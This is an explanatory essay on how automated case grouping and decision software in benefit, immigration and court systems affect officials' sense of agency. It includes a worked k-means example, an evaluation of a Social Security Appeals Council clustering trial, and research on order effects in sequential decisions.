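# Alienation and Loss of Agency Among Officials Who Decide Cases in Bulk With Automated Systems

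## Bulk case processing and the meaning of alienation

Benefit agencies, visa offices, tax authorities and some courts have to decide very large numbers of individual claims under one body of rules. Administrative lawyers call this mass adjudication. These bodies process cases in bulk by grouping similar ones, assigning them from shared queues, showing staff a shortened version of each file, and reusing the same reasons. Software now does much of this work. Critics say it alienates officials by separating them from their work, its result or the people it affects, so that they feel powerless or find the job meaningless. Critics also say it takes away officials' agency, meaning their actual power to examine a case and change its outcome. An official can experience either without the other, so evidence of one does not establish the other.

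### One claim in four steps

Suppose Peter Dorn, a 54-year-old warehouse worker, claims a disability benefit because of a back injury and depression. His 340-page file goes to an agency where an official, Helen Marsh, decides such claims.

The agency first uses a program to compare Dorn's age, diagnosis and last job with those of other waiting claimants, and it groups him with forty other people who hurt their backs in manual work. This technique, called clustering, sorts cases by computed similarity rather than by categories fixed in advance. Marsh sees only the claims in this group, though some that the program put elsewhere may resemble Dorn's more closely. She had no say in which features counted, and his depression may have counted for very little.

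The next step is distribution, in which a shared queue sends each task to whoever is free. In an older office, Marsh might have opened Dorn's file herself and kept it until the end, an arrangement known as case ownership. Here, one colleague has already checked his insurance record, Marsh gets the medical question between two other claims, and another colleague will handle any appeal. Marsh doesn't control which claims she gets or how fast they arrive, and she will probably never learn the outcome of Dorn's.

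Marsh opens a condensed file, a single screen that lists Dorn's diagnosis, treatment and work history, along with a suggested finding that he can do seated work. The summary leaves out a letter on page 212 of the full file, in which his sister writes that he cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. Marsh can open all 340 pages if she has time, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to.

Last, the agency applies a shared decision to the whole group. It has concluded that people with this injury and this work history can do seated jobs, so their claims fail. Marsh confirms the refusal, and the system attaches template reasons, which are prewritten text used in many letters with small changes. She may still take Dorn out of the group and decide his claim separately. The sister's letter would be her reason to do so, but she has not read it. She has the same formal authority as before the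 agency bought any software, but fewer occasions to use it.

Agencies do not always combine the four steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the US Social Security Administration that grouped similar appeals but left each one with the employee who would have handled it anyway.

### Why agencies process in bulk

The Social Security Administration also shows the pressure that produces these arrangements. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agency received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016 and that almost 700,000 claims went on to a hearing before a judge. The wait for a hearing ran from a few months to more than two years. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision. A quicker answer matters a great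 deal to applicants facing such waits, even if the official who gives it knows them less well.

Slow decisions were also inconsistent. Engstrom and colleagues note that some of the agency's judges granted benefits in over 90% of their cases and others in under 10%. Judges do hear different claims, but an influential 1978 study attributed the wide disparities to subjective factors, and the disparities persisted for decades afterwards. Deciding similar cases together, with the same reasoning, is an obvious remedy, but it does not make the reasoning correct.

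Defenders of bulk processing can also point out that busy officials simplify anyway, and often would not have read every page patiently without it. When staff at the Social Security appeals office studied errors in the agency's decisions, they found that nearly all were inadvertent. The likely cause was shortcuts that adjudicators had devised, which let them skip parts of the required analysis and usually still reach an acceptable result. A simplification that the agency designs, writes down and tests has some advantages over these shortcuts.

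The remaining argument is that speed on easy cases frees time for hard ones. Social Security's Quick Disability Determination process uses a predictive model to pick out claims that will probably succeed and whose evidence is easy to collect, and supporters hoped that the agency would use the time saved on more difficult claims. Managers decide whether that happens. At the appeals office, output rose from 94 cases per staff member in the 2009 fiscal year to 161 in 2017, after managers set numerical targets, reorganised the flow of cases and shortened training. Glaze and colleagues recount that the office used some of the slack for data analysis, training and quality review. That work may well have improved later decisions, but it did not itself give staff more time for difficult cases.

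### What alienation means

The word has a long history in philosophy, and its modern use owes most to Karl Marx. In manuscripts from 1844, Marx described wage labourers as alienated from the things they made. Wood (1998) explains in *Alienation* that Marx traced this to the labour itself, because the workers' own activity becomes foreign and hostile to them. Marsh's position resembles this in some ways. The refusal letter carries her name, but she only confirmed reasoning that came from elsewhere.

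The comparison also has a weak point. A factory owner takes the shoes from the shoemaker, but a benefit decision was never Marsh's property. Some separation between the official and the decision is deliberate and welcome, because citizens have good reason to want officials who apply the law rather than their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on alienation describes it as a problematic separation, so anyone who uses the concept needs a criterion for telling problematic separations from harmless ones. For officials, a reasonable criterion is whether the separation stops them from noticing and correcting a wrong decision.

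Sociologists needed something they could study with questionnaires. In *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), the American sociologist Melvin Seeman sorted the existing uses of the word into five meanings:

- Powerlessness is the expectation that one's own behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes one seeks.
- Meaninglessness is the inability to make sense of the events one takes part in, or to predict what will follow from one's acts.
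- Normlessness is the expectation that reaching a goal will take conduct of which others disapprove.
- Isolation is estrangement from a community and from what its members value.
- Self-estrangement is doing things only for an outside reward, such as pay, and finding nothing in the activity itself.

An official who approves refusals based on a summary might feel powerlessness and meaninglessness but none of the other forms of alienation. Researchers who study public employees have adopted these two in particular, and the survey scale for policy alienation, which measures how officials experience a policy they must carry out, is based on them.

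Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, applied the idea of alienation to public offices in a 1980 book about "street-level bureaucrats". These are teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens directly and have real discretion, meaning that the rules leave them room to choose between outcomes. Lipsky used "alienation" to mean a worker's relationship to the work, which might give rise to attitudes, rather than a state of mind. In his account, officials are alienated in four respects. First, they work on only segments of a case, because different offices handle different stages and each office considers only the attributes of a person that matter for its own categories. Second, they do not control the outcome, since other bodies often conclude the case and many clients' problems never end. Third, they do not control their raw material, which is the circumstances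 of people's lives. Even a good teacher, for example, has to work with children who arrive hungry. Fourth, they do not control the pace of their work.

Lipsky did not think the work was entirely alienating. Unlike assembly-line workers, officials made decisions and kept meeting a variety of people, and both of these tied them to the job. In the invented case, the summary and the shared decision reduce these two compensations. Lipsky also proposed, reasoning from the conditions of the work, that the weaker an official's connection with clients, the less the official will resist a reorganisation that weakens it further.

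Seeman (1967), in *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, tested whether unrewarding work produces the results that critics of industrial society expected, including a general sense of powerlessness. He found little support for this idea in a random sample of working men in one Swedish community. The men were not officials who decided claims, and a sense of powerlessness about life in general is broader than feeling powerless over a case file. Even so, a description of an office's workflow is not enough to establish how its officials feel.

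### Power, felt control and distance

Discussions of automated casework often conflate three things that the word "alienation" can cover. Actual power is the official's ability to examine the case, depart from the system's suggestion, and have that departure take effect. Felt control is the experience of causing the outcome, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Distance is how little contact the official has with the person affected and how little the official knows about them. The encyclopedia makes a similar distinction between objective alienation, which concerns a person's real situation, and subjective alienation, which concerns how that situation seems to the person.

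Before any of the changes described above, Marsh interviews claimants, decides their claims and thinks of the decisions as hers. We can then change one thing at a time.

Suppose a software update routes every grant she makes to a supervisor, who reverses most of them, and nobody tells her. She still interviews claimants and feels in charge, but she has less power than before.

Suppose instead that a false rumour spreads that supervisors reverse most grants, and Marsh begins to feel that her work makes no difference. Her decisions stand as before and she meets the same people, so only her felt control has fallen.

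Or suppose that the agency replaces interviews with written statements. She still decides every claim, her decisions stand, and she feels fully responsible for them. Only her distance from claimants has grown, because she no longer meets them.

Officials' feelings of powerlessness, their actual power, and the effects of their distance from claimants should be considered separately because each needs its own kind of evidence. One may still cause another, and a single reform may well change all of them. A survey can establish that officials feel powerless. To find out whether they are, a researcher has to look at what happens when they disagree with the system. Neither method will show whether distance harms claimants, because an official who never meets people may also be less open to charm, pity or prejudice.

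### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the best-known account of how computers change this kind of work, traces the same progression in two Dutch agencies over several decades. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens, decide with wide discretion, and use computers at most to store records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, contact runs through a computer, which assesses the case and leaves the official little to add. In a system-level bureaucracy, computers process routine cases from start to finish without an official. The remaining staff design and manage the system, control production, or answer the public's questions and complaints.

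The officials who first awarded student grants knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. This closeness also let officials award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and let a head of department decide that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each automated step required staff to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer-generated decision. A new law in 1986 fixed the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials.

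Ten years later the organisation was reorganising again. Students complained in large numbers, managers thought the "customer" had disappeared from view, and employees were unhappy because automation had left them with what Bovens and Zouridis call a "conveyor-belt job". This is among the more direct descriptions of alienated casework in the literature on automation, but it is brief and has no survey behind it. It appears in a list of reasons for the reorganisation and concerns people who typed in forms, not the officials who had once made the decisions, most of whom were gone by then.

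Their other case was speeding fines. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a reprimand, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed penalty. The new law also removed the chance of a smaller fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing. As with the grants, legislation and software removed discretion together, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the software caused.

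Discretion in these agencies moved to the people who turned statutes into code and had to decide what a vague term would mean in every case at once. An administrative court rejected one reading of the rules on travel expenses that designers had built into the student finance system. Bovens and Zouridis still thought that the legality of ordinary decisions had improved. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that legal quality rose strongly where an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily, a tendency now known as automation bias. On that evidence, the screen-level office, which has a person approve the computer's proposals, may be the worst of the three arrangements.

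The account covers only routine, formalised transactions in large agencies and expressly leaves out teachers, health workers and judges. It applies to visa and benefit decisions to the extent that the law has an if-then form, but fits poorly where the law requires an official to weigh interests.

### What automation adds

Lipsky was describing offices that ran on paper. In one of his examples, a New York City welfare office closed its doors at noon to avoid admitting more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process in an eight-hour day. For decades, long before Social Security had AI tools, its judges and decision writers produced rulings "in assembly line fashion", as Glaze and colleagues put it. A judge wrote instructions, a writer who worked separately turned them into a draft, and the draft went back to the judge. Fragmented work, stock phrases and strangers' files all predate the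 computer. The fair comparison for a new system is therefore that assembly line. Officials with time to know every claimant rarely existed, and using them as the baseline would make the old process look better than it was.

Software can limit the reasoning an official records more strictly than a paper form, which also steers the official but has margins to write in. Disability examiners at the first stage of a Social Security claim must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which takes them through a five-step legal test using screens and required fields, then generates the official explanation of the decision. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that such a program settles in advance which lines of reasoning an examiner can record. A judge who later reads the explanation cannot tell whether the examiner rejected an argument or had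 nowhere to enter it.

The main example in that opinion piece can be read another way. Social Security changed the program so that examiners could no longer use one rule to direct a decision, and the agency described this as preventing inadvertent use. If the rule did not belong there, the change prevented a mistake and took nothing of value from anyone.

The piece's second example, which is harder to explain away, is a risk assessment program that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to help decide whom to detain. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the program could make, and by one estimate this cut releases by half.

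## How algorithms group similar cases

The claims analysis tool and the detention program directly affect decisions by limiting what an official can record or recommend. A clustering program works earlier in the process, sorting the waiting cases without proposing outcomes. Helen Marsh might therefore read Peter Dorn's claim straight after a dozen similar ones. The effect on her control depends largely on how the program's designers define similarity, which they do before she opens a file.

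### From files to groups

A designer first has to turn each case into numbers. Age is already a number, but a category such as "main impairment" needs one column for each possible answer. A claimant whose main impairment is a back injury gets a 1 in the back column and a 0 in the others. Each case becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, which one can picture as a point in space. Facts that have no column do not affect how the algorithm groups cases.

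The designer then defines a distance between cases. The usual choice is straight-line distance, calculated by subtracting one vector from the other column by column, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The units affect the result. If the age column is in years, a gap of twenty years adds 400 to the squared distance, while a different main impairment adds only 2, and the groups will be little more than age bands. If the column is in decades, the same age gap adds 4. A person has to decide how many years of age difference should count as much as a different impairment, because this can't be settled statistically.

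Finally, an algorithm forms the groups. One of the simplest and best known is k-means. The user picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm searches for the grouping with the smallest value of

J = Σⱼ Σ(i in Cⱼ) ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector of case i, Cⱼ is group number j, and μⱼ is the centre of that group, meaning the average of its vectors. The double bars stand for distance. J is small when cases lie close to the centre of their own group. Trying every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with k provisional centres and alternates between two steps:

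1. Assign each case to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the cases in its group.

Neither step can increase J. The first puts each case in the group where it adds least to the total, and the second uses the average of each group's members, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Because the number of possible groupings is finite, the groups eventually stop changing. The final grouping may not be the best one, so users normally run the process from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J. The process assigns every case to a group, even a case that resembles none of the others.

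### How a second condition disappears

Suppose that Marsh's agency encodes only age, in decades, and main impairment, and that five claimants are waiting.

| Claimant | Age | Conditions in the file | Age column | Back column | Depression column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorn | 54 | Back injury and depression | 5.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Costa | 54 | Back injury | 5.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hale | 58 | Back injury | 5.8 | 1 | 0 |
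| Iqbal | 43 | Depression | 4.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Nowak | 31 | Depression | 3.1 | 0 | 1 |

The agency asks for two groups, and the algorithm happens to start with Costa and Hale as the centres, a poor choice. Everyone except Hale is at least as close to Costa as to Hale, so four people form one group and Hale is alone, with J at 10.5. Moving the larger group's centre to its average lowers J to 5.61. Dorn and Costa are now closer to Hale than to that new centre, so they change groups, which lowers J to 3.49. Moving the centres again lowers J to 0.83, and after that nobody changes groups. The final groups are the three people with back injuries and the two with depression.

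Dorn and Costa have identical vectors, so the distance between them is zero. Increasing the number of groups will not separate them, because whichever centre is nearest to one is also nearest to the other. Dorn's depression is still in his file but doesn't affect which group he is put in, though it may matter a lot legally. Engstrom and colleagues explain that Social Security tests whether a claimant has a severe impairment or a severe combination of impairments. Someone who could do seated work with a bad back alone might not manage it with depression as well.

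Recording every condition gives Dorn a 1 in both columns, but k-means with two groups still places him with the back injuries. With three groups, separating Iqbal and Nowak by age gives the lowest J, 0.77, while giving Dorn his own group gives 0.80. Slightly more weight on the depression column would reverse that result, so whether Dorn gets his own group depends on a small technical choice that Marsh would probably never hear about.

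Age causes the opposite problem. K-means places Hale, who is 58, very close to Dorn and Costa, who are both 54, because it does not account for the age thresholds in Social Security's rules. Ray and Sklar (2019), two former senior officials, point out in *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* that claimants' prospects improve at certain ages, such as 55. Reasoning that suits Hale's claim could therefore be wrong for Dorn's.

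### Grouping by metadata or by text

An algorithm can group cases by metadata, the short entries that staff have already recorded in a case management system, such as age, state and main impairment. It can instead group them by the wording of the documents, as Brazil's KAIROS project does with court filings.

One simple way to turn text into numbers is to count words. A common refinement multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If all of 10,000 filings contain "claimant", the word's weight is log(1), or zero. If only 100 contain "fibromyalgia", the word's weight is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Newer methods use a language model to produce the vector, so two filings that make the same point in different words can still be close.

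For text, designers often replace straight-line distance with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. With word counts, the cosine is 1 when two filings use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no words in common. A long filing and a short one can therefore count as similar if they discuss the same things.

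A text-based method would be more likely to detect Dorn's depression, if his filing mentions it. It could also pick up the legal argument, which a diagnosis field cannot. But filings can have similar wording for reasons unrelated to the merits. If one law firm uses the same paragraphs for all its clients, their cases may cluster because of who wrote them. Decisions have the same problem. Engstrom and colleagues report that a template supplies most of the stock language in Social Security's hearing decisions, so a designer would have to discount that language before comparing them. An official can also check a group based on age and diagnosis at a glance, but checking is much harder when a language model has produced the vectors.

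The effect of a poor grouping depends on how the grouping is used. Brazilian courts can settle many similar cases with one judgment, so a case placed in the wrong group may receive the wrong decision. In the American trial, grouping affected only the order in which people read files.

### The trial at the Social Security Appeals Council

The Appeals Council is the last stage of appeal inside the Social Security Administration. Attorneys and paralegals analyse a hearing judge's decision and recommend what to do, and the Council's own judges act on the recommendation. They do not ordinarily decide the whole claim afresh. According to Ray and Lubbers's *A Government Success Story* (2015), the Council can take up a case because of an apparent abuse of discretion, an error of law, findings without substantial evidence, or a broad question of policy or procedure. It can also act on new and material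 evidence.

Changing the order of cases seemed a promising way to save time because many appeals raise the same questions. Glaze and colleagues explain that an adjudicator who handles similar cases together might notice what they share and look up the relevant rules only once. Ray and Sklar add that people can repeat a line of thought more quickly when the next case requires it. Engstrom and colleagues call the arrangement "micro-specialization". An adjudicator might work only on back injuries for a while without becoming a permanent specialist in them.

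#### The data and the method

The project depended on records that the office had begun to collect for other reasons. In March 2008 the Council introduced an electronic form, the Appeals Case Analysis Tool, which replaced free-form notes with structured questions. Ray and Lubbers count more than 500 questions, and staff answer a selection that varies by case. The form also carried over information from earlier stages of the claim, which presumably explains how the program could compare appeals that nobody at the Council had yet read.

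Glaze and colleagues say the project used data from this form and from the hearing offices. Engstrom and colleagues describe a limited selection of data, mainly age, impairment and the claimant's state. They write "impairments" in one passage and "impairment" in another, so it is unclear whether a second condition like Dorn's would have counted. The entries needed a lot of cleaning. Ray and Sklar describe blank fields, typing errors and values that later entries had overwritten, any of which could put a case in the wrong group.

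The sources do not name the algorithm, and they disagree about what kind it was. Ray and Sklar mention both clustering and multivariate probit analyses. A probit model uses past examples to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the multivariate version handles several such outcomes together, while clustering needs no known outcomes. According to Engstrom and colleagues, *Implementation and Use of Electronic Case Management Systems in Federal Agency Adjudication* (2018), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, also describes a probit analysis. Engstrom and colleagues concluded from interviews that the working tool was more likely a form of unsupervised learning, the family of methods that includes k-means clustering. The office could have used both techniques, for example by first estimating which issues a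 case would raise and then grouping cases with similar estimates, but this is a guess.

#### The same cases in a different order

The office continued to assign cases to adjudicators at random, but now gave each adjudicator a suggested order that put similar cases next to each other. Ray and Sklar describe the project as assigning batches of similar cases, which suggests that the program influenced who got which cases. Engstrom and colleagues and Glaze and colleagues, whose descriptions are more specific, both say that it did not.

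The agency rejected a bolder design, in which specialist units would each have handled one area of law. The two main accounts give different reasons. Engstrom and colleagues cite concerns about unequal workloads. A unit handling complicated psychiatric claims, for instance, might finish far fewer cases than one with simpler files. Glaze and colleagues say the agency read the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, as forbidding units that specialise by type of case.

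Both reasons may well have applied. Managers could deal with unequal workloads by adjusting targets or the size of the units, but a legal bar would remain however well they balanced the work. Keeping random assignment avoided both problems. It also prevented anyone from using the groups to send a certain kind of claimant to an adjudicator with a reputation for refusing such claimants.

#### The missing legal issues

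The program grouped cases using only structured fields, so it left out the legal and regulatory issues, which appeared in the text of the hearing decisions. Engstrom and colleagues report that this omission made some branch chiefs, who managed the office's teams, more hesitant to adopt the tool.

Their hesitation makes sense given what the Council does. If Dorn and Costa both appeal, Dorn might argue that the judge ignored his depression, and Costa that the judge misdescribed his old job. Their ages and main impairments match, but researching one appeal would help an adjudicator little with the other. The tool was mainly meant to spare people repeated legal research, yet it had no direct information about which legal questions a case raised.

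The fields it used were still partial substitutes. Age affects which rules apply, and a claimant's state matters because federal appeals courts in different regions sometimes read the law differently. A group of claimants in their late fifties with back injuries, all from one state, would probably have more applicable law in common than a random group. How much more is unknown, and finding out would help greatly to show whether the tool worked for the reason its designers gave.

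### How far to trust the results

Reportedly, processing time fell by about 12% and the quality of the work improved by 7.5%. If the time saving is real, staff can finish nearly 14% more cases in the same hours.

Ray and Sklar call the second figure an improvement in work quality, but Engstrom and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a 7.5% reduction in cases that the Council's judges returned to the attorneys. Fewer returns suggest that the judges found fewer faults, but the figure would not capture faults that both the attorney and the judge overlooked. Grouping might make such faults more likely if it led everyone to concentrate on the main impairment. Neither account gives the original rate of returns. If judges had been returning 20 cases in every 100, a 7.5% reduction would bring that down to 18.5.

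Engstrom and colleagues found it unclear how the agency had calculated either number. Use of the tool was voluntary, and they suggest that the adjudicators who chose it may have been more motivated. If those adjudicators were already faster and more careful than their colleagues, comparing the two groups would misattribute that difference to the tool. Random assignment of cases makes it unlikely that the volunteers had easier ones, but it doesn't control for differences between the adjudicators.

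Comparing the same people before and after would raise another problem, because the office's numerical targets and new training were already increasing output. Figures from Ray and Lubbers work out to about 100 requests for review per employee in the 2011 fiscal year and about 146 two years later, a rise of 46%. These accounts give no date for the trial, but it must have taken place between the introduction of the electronic form in 2008 and the ACUS report of 2018. With output rising that fast, a before-and-after comparison could easily have shown a 12% saving even if the order of cases had no effect.

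A fairly simple experiment would have avoided both problems. The office could have given each adjudicator grouped cases in randomly chosen weeks and cases in the usual order in the others, then compared each adjudicator's results under the two arrangements.

The figures also come from fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. Gerald Ray, who helped run the appeals office during these changes, co-wrote the ACUS report, the paper with Sklar and the chapter by Glaze and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues took their numbers from the ACUS report. The chapter, the most recent of the four, gives no percentages and reports only that the project appeared to reduce processing time and rework, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

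### Whether grouping narrows the review

Engstrom and colleagues warn that clustering might lead an adjudicator to focus on one disability and pay too little attention to the claimant's other conditions. For example, after nine files about back injuries, Marsh knows which scans and passages she needs, and she may go straight to those in Dorn's file. The file also contains psychiatric notes, but none of her last nine decisions depended on anything similar.

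They raise the point about hearing judges, who have a legal duty to develop the record fully and fairly, and a heavier one if the claimant has no lawyer. The problem would differ at the Appeals Council, which is supposed to catch the mistake if a hearing judge has overlooked Dorn's depression. A reviewer who is thinking only about back problems could overlook it too.

This is still a prediction, which Engstrom and colleagues support with two court rulings, from 1996 and 2001, but no example from the trial. The opposite is also possible. An unusual detail may stand out more among similar files, and someone who no longer has to look up the rules for each case may read the evidence more carefully. Experiments on case order are the best way to find out which effect is stronger.

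A defender of the tool can say that it took nothing away from the adjudicators, who had the same cases and the same complete files and could ignore the suggested order. This is a good answer if the question is about actual power. An adjudicator who noticed Dorn's depression had as much authority to act on it as before, and the program did not recommend a result that the adjudicator would have had to override.

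Making the suggested order voluntary is a weaker answer to the worry that it might narrow adjudicators' attention, because those who choose it still read a run of similar files. Keeping the caseload unchanged does not help either, since any narrowing would come from the order of the files. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that voluntary use reduces the resistance judges might otherwise put up to interference with their authority. They add that this resistance may fade if the tool makes the work easier.

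Employees' freedom to refuse grouping also depends on the consequences of refusing. Ray and Sklar describe a system that calculated each employee's performance against the office's productivity expectations. If grouping did save 12% of the time, employees who refused it would have had to work faster to keep up with colleagues who used it. This falls short of compulsion, but over time a voluntary tool could become the normal way to meet a target.

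The reported measures are speed and returned work, so the trial provides no direct evidence about alienation. Some staff may have enjoyed becoming temporary experts in one kind of case, and others may have found a long run of back injuries monotonous, since the figures are compatible with both reactions.

### What the agency uses now

It is unclear whether the Appeals Council still groups cases this way. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues described the tool as in voluntary use. In 2022, Glaze and colleagues wrote about it in the past tense and said it had run for a limited time. Ray and Sklar mention that the office's data analysis team did not continue after they left, which may be part of the explanation.

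Another tool, Insight, became a regular part of the work. Glaze and colleagues say that appeals staff have had it since late 2017 and hearing staff since late 2018. The Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of its AI uses describes Insight as software that analyses the text of disability decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible problems. It examines one decision at a time and does not need to group cases. Because it extracts findings and reasons from the text, it could in principle supply the legal information that the clusters lacked.

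Insight also gives some reason for caution about the savings the agency reports for its own tools. Engstrom and colleagues report that internal reports credited Insight with shorter processing times, but that only 30% of users surveyed by the agency's Inspector General said it had improved them. The survey measured users' opinions rather than actual processing times, so it does not prove the internal reports wrong.

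The Social Security Administration now publishes an inventory of its current and planned AI uses. The agency still has reasons to want to save time. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits describes the backlog of cases waiting for review as unprecedented.

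## How the order and comparison of cases affect decisions

Even if grouping puts Dorn's claim after nine other back injury claims, Marsh should decide it only on his evidence and the law. Research on judges, loan officers and interviewers suggests that the earlier cases can also influence her decision. But a laboratory experiment on hiring found that people judged candidates more fairly when they saw them together.

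These studies are evidence about attention and judgment, but they do not measure alienation, because the researchers recorded what people decided and did not ask whether they felt powerless or detached. None of the decision-makers used a clustering program, so applying the results to grouped claims requires some inference.

### When one decision affects the next

The most direct evidence comes from US immigration courts. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges took them in order of arrival. If they decided on the merits alone, knowing the outcome of one case should not help to predict the next. The researchers tested this with a regression:

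Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error

Yₜ is 1 if the judge grants asylum in the current case and 0 if not, and Yₜ₋₁ is the same for the previous case. β₁ is the change in the chance of a grant when the previous decision was a grant rather than a denial. A negative value means that judges switch between granting and denying more often than the merits would lead them to. The controls include the judge's usual grant rate for similar applicants, the judge's last five decisions, and recent decisions by other judges in the same court. A surge of strong claims, for example after a new war, would make neighbouring decisions more alike, so it cannot explain a negative β₁.

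Across all cases, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. This average includes many judges who accept or reject almost everyone from certain countries, so the previous case can have little effect on those decisions. Chen and colleagues excluded these near-automatic decisions and looked only at consecutive cases on the same day that had reached the court by the same route. The effect rose to 3.3 points, enough to change about 1.6% of the decisions in that sample. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials. The average grant rate was 29%.

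A grant lowered the next applicant's chances by about 2 percentage points when the two applicants came from different countries, and by about 6 when they came from the same country. Clustering would put similar cases next to each other more often.

Nobody can be certain which of these asylum decisions were wrong, so the researchers also studied two groups whose decisions they could check. One was a group of Indian loan officers in an earlier experiment, who each judged six old loan applications per session in random order. The experimenters knew how the loans had turned out. Officers who earned the same reward for every approval, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 points, which implies that the order reversed 9% of their decisions. When pay depended on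 accuracy, the gap almost disappeared in the full group and fell to about 5 points among officers with moderate approval rates. Officers who spent longer on a file were also less affected by their previous decision.

The other group was baseball umpires, who call a strike when they judge that a pitch passed through the strike zone. A tracking system had recorded the true position of about 1.5 million pitches that umpires judged. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch they judged. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

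The previous case therefore seems to matter most when the current one is hard to judge and the decision-maker has little time or incentive to study it. Dorn's claim may well be hard to judge because it depends on how two conditions combine.

If Marsh behaved like the asylum judges, having just refused nine people like Dorn would slightly improve his chances, whereas the usual worry about grouping is that she would refuse him too. His result would still depend partly on who happened to be ahead of him in the queue. Marsh might also overlook his depression because she is thinking about back problems, and at the same time lean towards approval because she has refused so many people in a row.

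### Why decisions might alternate

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that long streaks are unlikely in a random sequence. People who see a coin land heads four times often expect tails next. Similarly, a judge who has just granted two claims may expect the third to be weak before opening the file, and this expectation will affect the decision more if the evidence is ambiguous.

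A self-imposed quota does not explain why asylum judges and umpires reacted more strongly to their latest decision than to earlier ones, even when the number of recent positive decisions was the same. A judge who aimed to grant three claims in ten would consider how many recent applicants had succeeded, but not the order of those decisions. Loan officers did not clearly react more strongly to their latest decision, though the data included far fewer of their decisions.

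Another possibility is that people were still learning how strict to be. This seems unlikely for umpires, because the rules define the strike zone. It is harder to dismiss for the judges, because those with less than eight years' experience showed a stronger effect, as one would expect if they were still learning.

Umpires were more likely to switch after correct calls than after mistakes, which suggests that they were not trying to compensate a team for a doubtful call. Nor could asylum judges compensate one applicant through a decision about another. Judges may worry about looking too lenient or too harsh to outsiders who distrust streaks, but the loan officers had no such reason to alternate, because they knew that nobody would report the order of their decisions.

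In the loan experiment, most sessions contained four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who had worked this out would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. Nobody told the officers about this ratio. Those with the most money at stake had the best reason to work it out, but they alternated less than those on the flat reward.

Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weaker. The gambler's fallacy would influence Marsh before she opened Dorn's file, while a contrast effect would influence her as she read it. Both would hurt Dorn's chances equally, but they might need different remedies. Teaching officials that streaks are normal could reduce the gambler's fallacy, but it probably would not stop a moderately injured claimant from looking healthy compared with a severely injured one.

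In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat the asylum findings as a sign that judges "occasionally" commit the gambler's fallacy. "Occasionally" seems fair for an effect this size. They left case-classification tools out of their review, so they do not address whether grouping cases strengthens the effect.

### What a grouped order could do

Suppose Marsh decides 1,000 claims and approves 40% of them. If the claims are in mixed order, a claimant is 2 percentage points less likely to be approved after an approval than after a refusal. If similar claims are grouped together, the difference is 6 points. These figures roughly match those for consecutive asylum applicants from different countries and from the same country, respectively.

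| | Mixed order | Grouped order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval after a refusal | 40.8% | 42.4% |
| Chance of approval after an approval | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| Total approvals | 400 | 400 |
| Decisions changed by the order | About 10 | About 29 |

In the grouped order, about 600 claims follow a refusal, and each has a chance of approval that is 2.4 points too high. That produces about 14 extra approvals. The other 400 follow an approval and have a chance that is 3.6 points too low, which produces about 14 extra refusals. These errors cancel out in the totals, so a manager who checked only Marsh's totals would not notice the bias. Chen and colleagues give a general formula for the share of decisions that change, −2β₁a(1 − a), where a is the approval rate. It assumes that the bias leaves the overall approval rate the same.

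Grouping could also shift the harm from some claimants to others, because some groups contain stronger claims. In a hypothetical caseload, 700 of 1,000 claims of a strong type deserve approval, as do 300 of 1,000 claims of a weak type. Each approval lowers the next claimant's chance of approval by 6 percentage points, and a refusal has no effect. If Marsh reads all the claims in random order, she approves about 672 of the strong type and 272 of the weak type. If she reads each type separately, she approves about 660 and 283. The total stays the same, but people with strong claims do worse because most of them now follow an approval.

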